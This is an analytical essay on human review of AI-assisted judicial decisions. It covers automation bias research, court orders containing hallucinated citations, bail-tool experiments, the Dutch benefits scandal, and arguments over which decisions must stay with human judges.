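A judge who signs an AI-written draft protects the parties only if she notices when it is wrong, and people who supervise machines often fail to notice. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking automation bias, and they first studied it in cockpits. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which students watched the gauges of a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it noticed 59% of the time, while those without it noticed 97% of the same problems. Both groups had the same accurate gauges.

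Doctors make similar mistakes. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues combined studies of software that advises on medical decisions and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. These studies establish that the problem exists, but they used much simpler aids than a language model and don't measure how often a judge today would miss an invented precedent.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

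Divided attention explains much of why reviewers miss a machine's errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which drew on research in aviation, medicine and the military and argued that automation bias comes from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to whatever a machine already seems to be handling, which is sensible if the machine is usually right. A judge with a full list of hearings has the same competing demands.

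The more reliable the machine is, the harder it is for reviewers to stay alert. Suppose a judge reviews ten drafts a day. If 3% contain an error, she gets a faulty draft about every three working days and stays suspicious. If only 0.2% do, she gets one about every ten weeks, and by then she may have stopped looking for errors.

Reviewers also have more to check. *L'IA et les tribunaux* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Marie-Anne Paquette, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, sees longer filings since AI made them easy to produce, and that her judges may now have to check every authority a filing cites. A Canadian database, which can only include misuse that somebody noticed, contained 8 decisions that noted a misuse of AI in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026, according to *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026).

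Errors are harder to notice in fluent text than in clumsy text, and an explanation can make them even harder to catch. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave a wrong verdict while rating their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that the legislature had since amended. A reviewer who checked only the answers marked as doubtful would miss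 all these errors.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Nobody has comparable figures for judges, but Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, plausibly argues that lawyers did their most important thinking when they faced a blank page, and that a ready draft removes the occasion for it.

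Finally, a reviewer can face more blame for overruling a machine than for following it. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software rated as dangerous and he attacks someone, reporters will ask why she ignored the warning. If the software recommended release, she can point to the recommendation. The economist Alex Albright compared similar bail decisions in Kentucky made with and without a recommendation, and found that recommending leniency made judges considerably more lenient. Albright attributes this to the cover the recommendation gave them. Judges are also safe from blame when they follow a recommendation to jail a defendant, because nobody can show that he would have committed no crime if released.

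### More drafts and less time for each

Suppose a court's AI system produces 1,000 drafts a year and 3% of them contain a false authority, meaning a precedent or statute that doesn't exist or doesn't say what the draft claims. Suppose also that reviewers spend half an hour on each draft and catch 80% of these errors. Six of the 30 drafts with false authorities would get through.

The court is pleased with the system and triples its output without hiring anyone. The reviewers' 500 hours now have to cover 3,000 drafts, or ten minutes each, and their catch rate falls to 50%, so 45 of the 90 bad drafts get through. The model is as accurate as before and every draft still carries a signature, but the number of faulty rulings has risen from 6 to 45. To keep it at 6, the reviewers would have had to catch 84 of the 90 bad drafts, or 93%, with a third of the time per draft.

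Buying a better model could limit the number of errors that get through, even if the reviewers caught none. If only 0.2% of the 3,000 drafts contained a false authority, at most 6 bad drafts could get through. But if the reviewers caught none of those, the litigants' only protection would be the model's accuracy. The court should then justify the system by the model's measured error rate and stop citing human review as the safeguard.

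### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on how judges treat a machine's advice comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomised which hearings came with the recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and decided another 943 without it.

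As in the New York bail study, nobody knows how the people whom the judge treated more strictly would otherwise have behaved, but randomisation gets round this. Let *b* be the share of arrestees who would misbehave if they received a signature bond. Let *m* be the share of all arrestees who receive one and misbehave, and *w* the share who receive one and behave well. The judge errs when someone she released on a signature bond misbehaves, and also when she demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well. The share of people in this last situation is (1 − *b*) − *w*, so

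error rate = *m* + (1 − *b*) − *w*.

Nobody knows *b*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's therefore cancels *b* and leaves only the difference in *m* − *w*. Suppose *m* is 14% and *w* is 56% without the recommendation, and 15% and 57% with it. Then *m* − *w* is −42 points in both groups, so the recommendation has not changed the error rate.

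That is roughly what happened. The recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the tool from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not significantly change the error rate. The judge rejected 162 of the 335 recommendations of cash bail and 70 of the 613 recommendations of a signature bond. The tool would have made more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime if it had decided alone, and it tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

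The judge corrected some of the tool's mistakes, which is evidence for human review, but she did as well without its advice. The trial is weaker evidence that review will work when courts use AI to write. A bail recommendation is one word, and the judge still has to make the decision herself after seeing the defendant. An AI draft already includes the reasons, so a judge can adopt it without having formed a view.

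### Overriding a score unevenly

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that fears of automation bias in court exceed what the evidence supports. Judges often override risk scores, and the scores have had modest effects at most. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score at sentencing, the score's influence declined over the years, when it should have grown if judges were becoming more dependent on it.

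Judges don't always follow a machine's advice, but overriding it is useful only if they do so in the right cases. In Virginia, whether judges were more lenient than the score advised depended on the defendant's age, marital status and employment, and judges gave Black defendants longer sentences. Albright found a similar pattern in an earlier study of Kentucky, where judges more often departed from the recommended release without money bail for Black defendants than for others with the same moderate score.

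Angelova and colleagues examined whether judges improve on a program's recommendations when they override them. Some of the 62 judges in their sample did, apparently by using relevant facts the program lacked, such as the aggravating circumstances of a violent charge. Judges who did worse than the program were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave. An observer who counted only how often judges disagreed with the software could not tell the two groups apart.

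Lumbroso points out that Virginia counted how often judges complied with its guidelines but did not require them to record their reasons in a form others could assess. The racial pattern emerged only when economists analysed thousands of cases. A Black defendant who received a longer sentence than the score advised could not have known that he was part of this pattern.

### Tests with language models

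Researchers know much less about how judges handle AI-written text. The largest experiment so far, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomised 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group received an AI assistant grounded in Pakistani law, along with training in its use. Another received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and a control group received only the course. In a district with median exposure to the assistant and its training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly.

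The result counts against the worry that faster courts must be sloppier, but it doesn't show that the judges caught the assistant's errors, because the researchers didn't plant errors and count how many the judges caught. Appeals are a weak substitute for that test, because a party appeals over a false precedent only if someone discovers that it is false, and a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer may never find out. The researchers also assessed the quality of the judges' writing, partly with a language model, but well-written reasons can still rely on the wrong legal authority.

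In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with a legal research tool that retrieves real sources. Both systems improved the work overall. But compared with students who used no AI, those who used o1-preview handed in more hallucinated material, and those who used the research tool handed in about the same amount. The students could have looked up every authority, but some evidently didn't, so the quality of the final work depended partly on what the tool gave them.

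In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases to diagnose with the help of a language model's recommendations. Half of the doctors received correct recommendations throughout, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Part of that gap arose because the second group had fewer correct recommendations to help them, so the gap overstates how far the errors misled them. Still, these doctors had recent training and knew they were taking part in a study, so they were better placed to catch errors than a tired judge at the end of the week.

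### American orders that skipped review

In several well-known failures, nobody read the text closely enough for automation bias to matter. Two American court orders withdrawn in 2025 are examples. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order in a civil rights case that named people who were not parties, misquoted state law and relied on sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals issued a decision in a securities lawsuit that contained invented quotations, some attributed to the defendants. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* lists these errors in a speech by the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, who had asked both judges to explain.

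Wingate wrote that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information from the case docket. Several lawyers normally review his drafts, but this one reached the public record before they had, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. His chambers had no rules on AI. Neals wrote that a law school intern had done research with ChatGPT "without authorization, without disclosure", and against chambers policy (FedScoop). That decision also went out without the usual review (TribLive).

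The parties' lawyers found the mistakes. Wingate replaced his order and at first spoke only of "clerical errors", though he later called its release "a lapse in human oversight" (Fox News). Both judges had signed the final rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025), so Senator Grassley argued that it didn't matter whether an intern or a clerk had caused the errors. He complained that courts fine lawyers for the same conduct while some judges seem to think that accountability applies to lawyers but not to judges. The judges answered for the errors by explaining them to Grassley and changing their procedures, but only after he wrote to them. Grassley also noted that both cases involved well-resourced parties, and worried that the truth might never have come out if a litigant without a lawyer had received such an order.

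Some lawyers facing sanctions did not check their filings. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, two attorneys admitted they had electronically signed filings they had not reviewed, and the judge wrote of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp" (Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026)). In Louisiana, a clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, and the judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations (The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). A New York lawyer swore that she manually checks her citations against legal databases. The court called it "obviously false" that she had done so this time, because a manual check would have immediately exposed each fabricated citation (The Volokh Conspiracy's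 *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026)).

These cases are little help in estimating how many errors a careful reader catches, but they show that a signature, or even a sworn description of one's usual process, is poor evidence that anyone read the document. A clearer example of automation bias comes from Turkey, where an enforcement office relied on a model's incorrect calculation of rent even though its file contained the correct figures in documents that neither side disputed (*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026)).

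### Two decisions in Quebec

The Quebec judgment that La Presse reported on in March 2026 involved far more money. The Superior Court ordered the defendants in a commercial fraud case to pay more than $120 million, and they allege on appeal that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that don't exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed the use of AI. The judge was responsible for checking the authorities, whoever or whatever supplied them. There is no public account of how the citations got into the judgment, and so far the appeal is the only way anyone has had to answer for them. The province's courts responded in general terms by issuing guidelines on AI later that year.

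In August 2025 a Quebec arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed a claim for $1.225 million in an award that cited three nonexistent court cases, a fake academic article and a nonexistent arbitral award. According to Gowling WLG, it also cited a real labour tribunal decision that didn't support his point. The losing parties went to court. Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had chosen an arbitrator for his expertise and were entitled to have him exercise it himself. A mistake of law would not have been enough to overturn it. Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) reports Sheehan's view that Jeanniot had abdicated his role as decision-maker.

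A comment posted in Jeanniot's name below that article disputes this, saying that he wrote the whole award alone, that his reasoning was complete in itself, and that the references came later. If that is true, he had formed his own judgment before any invented source entered the text, as the rules on AI drafting recommend. The parties still lost months and had to appoint a new arbitrator because nobody had looked up a handful of citations.

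### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials spent much of the 2010s looking for fraud in childcare benefit claims with the help of a self-learning algorithm. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but nobody told them why the system had assigned a high score, according to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

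An official in that position can see that the computer has flagged a mother for possible fraud, but not that it did so partly because she has two passports. If he finds that a receipt is missing, that seems to confirm the suspicion. If he knew the passports had contributed to the flag, he might ask whether an unflagged family would also have a receipt missing.

The algorithm was only part of the problem. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall or error, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Independent human review was therefore available but failed for years, for reasons unrelated to software.

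The reviewers did not take most of the blame. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. An election was due two months later, and Rutte remained prime minister after it. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and the state began to compensate the parents. Most failures of automation lead to less accountability than this, but it came years after families had lost their savings and homes.

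### The moral crumple zone

The blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human operator who had little power to control it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the people who designed and bought it.

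One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. They reacted wrongly, and 228 people died. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors. Elish doesn't deny them, but she asks how much control the pilots really had after years of relying on automation to fly.

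The reviewers who had 500 hours to check 3,000 drafts are in the same position. The court's administrators chose the software and set the pace, but each faulty order carries the name of a judge who had ten minutes to read it. A disciplinary body that examined one such order would find a false citation she could have looked up, and might well call it negligence. It would have to examine her workload to find the real cause.

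Elish's term doesn't fit every reviewer who makes a mistake. Wingate and Neals could have held an order back until somebody had read it, and the two Mississippi lawyers could have read the filings they signed. A reviewer deserves the blame if she had enough time and information to find the error and could have rejected the text without penalty. The Dutch civil servants didn't have enough information, however much time they had.

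Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, extended the criticism from individual reviewers to the rules that rely on them in a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because a human in the process makes the systems look safe. He would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before relying on it. The Dane County results suggest that his conclusion is too sweeping for bail, where the judge did improve on the tool. But his demand for evidence is still reasonable, since only a trial could show that the judge did so.

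### What improves review

Defenders of human review reply that most of these failures involved bad review or none, and that courts can do better. They add that a ban wouldn't end the use of AI. In 2024 several judges of Quebec's Superior Court were already using AI tools on their own, without oversight, so the court set up a supervised experiment (Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026)).

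Some evidence suggests that training helps. In Pakistan, judges with training specific to the assistant used it four times as much as those who had only the general course. The training also shifted their requests from open-ended legal questions, where answers are hard to verify, towards summaries and improving text. Improving a judge's own text is a safe use because she knows what she meant. Summaries are less safe because they may leave things out. Training may therefore help most by changing what people ask for. Qazi's doctors had plenty of training, but bad advice could still mislead them.

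A court can also make the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who planned healthier meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, and others had to wait or ask for the advice. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants disliked them, so busy staff will be tempted to click past such a step. In areas of law he knows particularly well, Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, already decides before he asks AI for a draft (Minnesota Lawyer (2026)). But the Quebec arbitration suggests that deciding first does not help reviewers catch errors in the citations.

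The most promising remedy for invented citations is to require a copy of every cited case. Wingate now has staff print each case an opinion cites and attach it to the final draft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so this check works even if the reviewer is tired and trusts the machine. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia who encountered invented citations in a 2024 family case, similarly asks parties for the full text of the decisions they rely on. This is consistent with the experiments on explanations, where Kim and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check. Someone still has to read the printout to notice when the draft misdescribes a real case.

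Wingate and Neals have also added layers of review. If a first reviewer catches 80% of 30 errors and a second catches 80% of the remaining six, about one error survives. But the second reviewer may check less carefully because a colleague has already approved the draft. If she catches only 30% of the six, she removes about two errors and about four survive. She is more likely to find the remaining errors if she starts from the sources and doesn't know what her colleague concluded.

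## Keeping some decisions for people regardless of accuracy

Better review makes a court's rulings more accurate, but some lawyers and philosophers think that certain rulings would lack authority if a machine made them, even if it never made a mistake. On this view, a reserved decision is one that requires a human decision-maker however well a machine performs. One reason to reserve a decision is Lyria Bennett Moses's argument that judges must be people whom the law could put on trial. There are several other reasons, and they apply to different decisions.

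### Reasons a judge can defend

Courts and agencies have a duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions. Cofone argues that they still have this duty when they use AI, though AI sometimes makes it harder to fulfil. For example, the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims could not have defended fraud scores that nobody had explained to them.

A family judge might use software to assess which parent is more likely to keep to a contact arrangement. The software gives the father a higher score, and the mother asks why. If the judge can answer that the mother missed six of the last ten handovers, and explain why that matters for the child, the reasoning is the judge's own, even if the software found the pattern first. If the judge can only say that the father scored higher, she is passing on a result she cannot defend. An expert witness might have given the same opinion, but the judge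 could have questioned the expert before accepting it. Requiring written reasons would not help the mother, because, as *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) notes, chatbots can now simulate reasoning.

Human judges don't always defend their real reasoning either. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons left out what seems to have influenced their decisions. The duty to defend one's reasoning rules out only decisions that nobody can defend. It allows a good deal of delegation, because a judge who works through a machine's analysis and agrees with it can defend it as her own.

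### Punishment and the jury

Another argument applies mainly to criminal punishment. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, thinks the unease jurors feel about possibly hurting an innocent person is an essential part of judging. Chakravarti argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that an AI tool measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must also consider what kind it is. Two defendants might each look 95% likely to be guilty. In one case, the doubt is about a witness's eyesight, and the jurors may resolve it by reviewing her testimony. In the other, the police never tested the knife, so further discussion won't help and the jurors may have to acquit.

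Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared serving as jurors because they believed that judgment and punishment belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had acknowledged this hesitation by adopting the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt". Whitman suggests that requiring unanimity gave jurors further "moral comfort" because twelve people shared the responsibility. For Chakravarti, a verdict shows that a group of people is willing to answer for a punishment.

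But sharing responsibility among twelve people also leaves each of them with less of it. Juries usually give no reasons, and nobody can discipline a juror for an honest mistake. A jury's verdict may have the moral seriousness that Chakravarti values but fail Cofone's test, because no one has to defend the reasoning behind it. Most criminal convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, without a jury. The argument could apply instead to the judge who sentences those defendants, but it gives no reason to keep a dispute over a faulty camera for people to decide.

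### Cases no rule foresaw

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, so general rules fail to settle some unusual cases. For example, a law might require courts to evict any tenant who is two months behind on rent. If a tenant fell behind because her landlord closed the account she had always paid into, the wording would cover her, though lawmakers almost certainly did not intend it to.

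Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* uses "conscience" to mean the ability to see that a mechanically correct outcome is unacceptable and to find a lawful way to avoid it. According to the article, few cases need conscience, but a case that looks routine can turn out to need it. This makes it harder to give machines only the easy cases, because somebody has to notice when a case is no longer easy.

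A language model doesn't follow a fixed list of rules, so it would probably notice the problem if the tenant told it about the closed account. Better machines would remove the worry that machines overlook exceptions, but the stronger version of the argument is about authority. Whoever decides an unforeseen case makes a choice that the legislature left open, and needs a mandate to make it, which a judge gets from her appointment.

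### An answer from an equal

According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), the central question about legitimacy is why some people may hold power over others in a society of free and equal people. Courts can justify their power partly by pointing to the losing party's role in the process. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller held that adjudication gives people a special form of participation, in which they present evidence and arguments for a decision in their favour (discussed in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022). Jeremy Waldron adds that legal procedure treats people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

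A litigant who argues before a judge is addressing a fellow citizen, who lives under the same laws and could one day be a litigant too. A program may change its output in response to a good argument, but it is not a fellow citizen. In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher raised a broader version of this worry about "algocracy", the takeover of public decision-making by algorithms. According to *Algocracy in the Judiciary* (Flórez Rojas, 2025), Danaher feared that people would lose the chance to take part in decisions, and he saw no remedy that didn't sacrifice something else of value, such as efficiency.

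The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* describes a weaker condition, that people can reach a person with the authority to review and change an automated outcome. This would let a machine decide first. It suits parking fines, since most drivers pay and the few who object can have a person review the fine. It is a poor fit for bail, because a defendant might spend three nights in jail before reaching a person, and the review can't undo that.

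### The non-delegable core

The statistician David Hand and Zeynep Engin, who works on government use of algorithms, introduced the idea of a "non-delegable core" in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). It consists of the public functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, even if AI could perform them well. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, include any decision that

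- determines fundamental rights,
- exercises coercive power,
- has irreversible consequences, or
- needs a moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance.

A person must take part in making these decisions, rather than only supervise from a distance or review the output afterwards.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A sufficiently impressive machine might weaken his argument. Engin and her co-authors argue that a machine cannot bear responsibility, however good its judgment might become. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting consequences from bearing them. A sentencing program might forecast exactly what ten years in prison would do to a defendant's children. If the sentence is unjust, a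 judge can lose her post and her reputation, but altering the program only repairs it.

Read literally, the list covers an enormous number of decisions. It includes even speeding fines, which exercise coercive power and which cameras already trigger automatically. Engin and her co-authors leave specialists in each field to draw the boundary, so the idea is clear enough for a murder trial but gives little guidance on small claims. They also extend it to patterns across many decisions, such as a platform's decisions about which posts to remove. There they would require an institution that continuously monitors the overall effect and can correct it, but not a person to make each decision.

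### Why better systems are harder to overrule

Engin and Hand call their central difficulty the accountability-capability paradox. As a system improves, the pressure to delegate decisions to it grows, and people become less able to second-guess it.

A judge has good reason to review a case before deferring to a system that is only slightly more accurate than she is. Suppose she decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 90% right, while the system gets 92% of the same cases right and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Only the system is right in 92 cases, and only the judge is right in 72. When they disagree, the system is therefore right only 56% of the time.

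If the system's accuracy rises to 99%, it disagrees with the judge in 108 cases and is right in 99 of them, or 92%. A judge who knows these figures and has no special information about a case should nearly always defer to the system. She still signs every ruling, but her own view hardly affects the outcome.

The judge would have to follow her own view in all 108 disputed cases to keep the decisions hers, and that would produce 90 more wrong rulings than the system alone. Engin and colleagues accept that a state also fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would improve people's lives. They conclude that institutions must be designed to keep people in authority, because further technical progress increases the pressure to defer to AI. But no design eliminates the 90 extra errors. Anyone who would reserve criminal verdicts for people has to tell some defendants that a more fallible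 judge is better because she can answer for her mistakes, and an innocent defendant might reasonably prefer the system.

A court could reduce the number of wrong decisions by giving the 108 cases where the judge and the system disagree a full hearing before a fresh panel of judges. In the 892 cases where they agree, both are wrong in only one, on these assumptions. People would still make the decisions, and they would spend their time on the cases where a mistake is most likely.

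Engin and colleagues use Robodebt to illustrate the pressure to delegate. This Australian scheme sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare benefits. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing in the next six therefore appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, so the benefits she had properly claimed while out of work looked like an overpayment. The government gradually removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, to establish who was accountable.

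Robodebt shows how readily an agency gives up human review, but it is a poor example of the paradox because officials were not deferring to a system that outperformed them. The calculation was crude, and a caseworker with a few payslips could have seen what was wrong with it.

### A second AI as the checker

If people can't keep up with a system, an agency might have another AI check it. Engin and Hand reject this for decisions in the non-delegable core. Suppose one system refuses a man's asylum claim and a second confirms the refusal. The second system may catch many errors, and the agency may have good reason to use it, but no person has decided his claim. Adding a third system to check the second would make the process more complicated without adding anyone who understands the result or must answer for it.

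One objection is that the head of the agency could answer for both systems. Engin and her co-authors describe how ministers traditionally took responsibility for every decision made under their authority, though a minister can't have seen more than a few of those decisions. It isn't obvious why a minister can answer for a thousand civil servants but not for a program. Engin and her co-authors reply that the people who write a system's rules have not decided the cases those rules failed to foresee. When a civil servant handles such a case, the minister can question them and, if necessary, dismiss them.

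This reply is convincing for asylum claims, where any applicant's story may raise something new. It is much weaker for a child benefit that depends only on the child's age, because the people who wrote the rule decided nearly every case in advance.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the main justifications for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), including accuracy, participation and the need for reasons. He concluded that none supports a general right to a human decision. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court if a system was inaccurate or discriminatory. He also doubts that human decision-making is much worth protecting, and writes that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects" (quoted in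 Chen and colleagues).

The delays and cost of human courts strengthen his case. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, describes a sharp rise in court fees. A cleaner who is owed £900 and cannot afford the fee gets no answer at all, from an equal or anyone else. The Nation (2026) is sceptical of AI's promoters but agrees that there is a "justice gap", which nearly a century of reform has done little to close. Gentile mentions reports that China's "smart courts" have helped with a backlog, but she doubts that automation can fully solve the problem, since courts depend on people being able to take part and contest what happens. That is a serious objection to replacing a hearing, but it has less force for the cleaner, who would not have had one.

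People also obey rules that officials apply mechanically. A tax office charges the same penalty to everyone who files a day late, and few people think the penalty is illegitimate just because nobody deliberated over each case. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested in 1977 that the law might seem more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work, because a computer would ignore a litigant's race and wealth unless somebody programmed it to be biased.

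The comparison works best for fixed rules. A legislature chose the late-filing penalty in public, and a taxpayer who was in hospital can usually ask a person to waive it. When a machine weighs a defendant's remorse, no legislature has decided how much remorse should count. Engin and colleagues also grant that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge, but they reply that these advantages improve what the system does and that somebody still has to answer for it. Huq's argument therefore seems strong against a right covering every official decision and weaker against a narrow one for criminal punishment.

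### What Article 22 guarantees

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people a limited right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, so it can cover a bank's automatic refusal of a loan but not a film recommendation.

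The right has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, she can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect her and doesn't say that these must include human intervention. Article 22 could therefore allow a parliament to let a program decide small claims, though other law might prevent this, such as the right to an independent and impartial tribunal in the European Convention on Human Rights. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive, which does require at least a right to human intervention when a law authorises such decisions.

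The word "solely" also limits the article, because a decision may fall outside it if a person takes part. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement doesn't count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A bank clerk's approval therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

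A court would still have to decide how much reliance is too much. The judge in Dane County rejected almost half of the tool's recommendations for cash bail, so under a similar rule she would probably count as having made her own decisions. A judge who adopted 98% of a system's drafts would be a harder case, because she might be deferring to the system or the drafts might be good.

### Whether people see AI judges as fair

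People in experiments generally rate AI judges as less fair than human ones. In a 2022 study, Chen and colleagues had 1,710 Americans read about a man who sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. The story described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

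Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7 when an algorithm decided. This gap did not differ significantly between the scenarios, although the researchers had thought an algorithm might be more acceptable for a refund than for a prison sentence. When they repeated the bail scenario with 5,086 people, the gap was 0.58 points. In that study, a hearing added 0.29 points on average and an interpretable decision added 0.30.

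These gains did not differ significantly between human and AI judges, so the gap remains if both offer the same procedure. But an AI judge that offers both a hearing and an interpretable decision gains about 0.58 points, just enough to match a human judge who offers neither. A human judge might offer neither in an overloaded small claims court that decides on paper, but a defendant in a criminal trial already has a hearing.

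Further analysis suggested that participants preferred the human judge more for expected accuracy and thoroughness than for the expectation that a human would understand John or let him have his say. If so, published evidence of a system's accuracy might reduce the gap. But this analysis was exploratory, and participants who already disliked the AI judge may have rated it less accurate for that reason.

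Giving reasons also seems to make decisions look fairer. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach tested 4,250 people on public decisions outside the courts, such as how to allocate refugees across a country or assign daycare places. Participants again rated automated decisions as less fair, but decisions seemed fairer to them when the reasons were specific enough to the individual case.

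In the largest of these experiments, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, and even minimal scrutiny closed the gap. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair but saw decisions by a human and an AI together much as they saw human decisions.

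All these participants were judging someone else's case. A person who has just lost custody of a child might care much more than they did about who decided, or might care only about the result.

*Fair governance with humans and machines* (undated) notes that perceived fairness affects whether people see government action as legitimate and comply with the law. But these experiments measure perceived fairness, so they cannot settle whether an AI judge would be legitimate.

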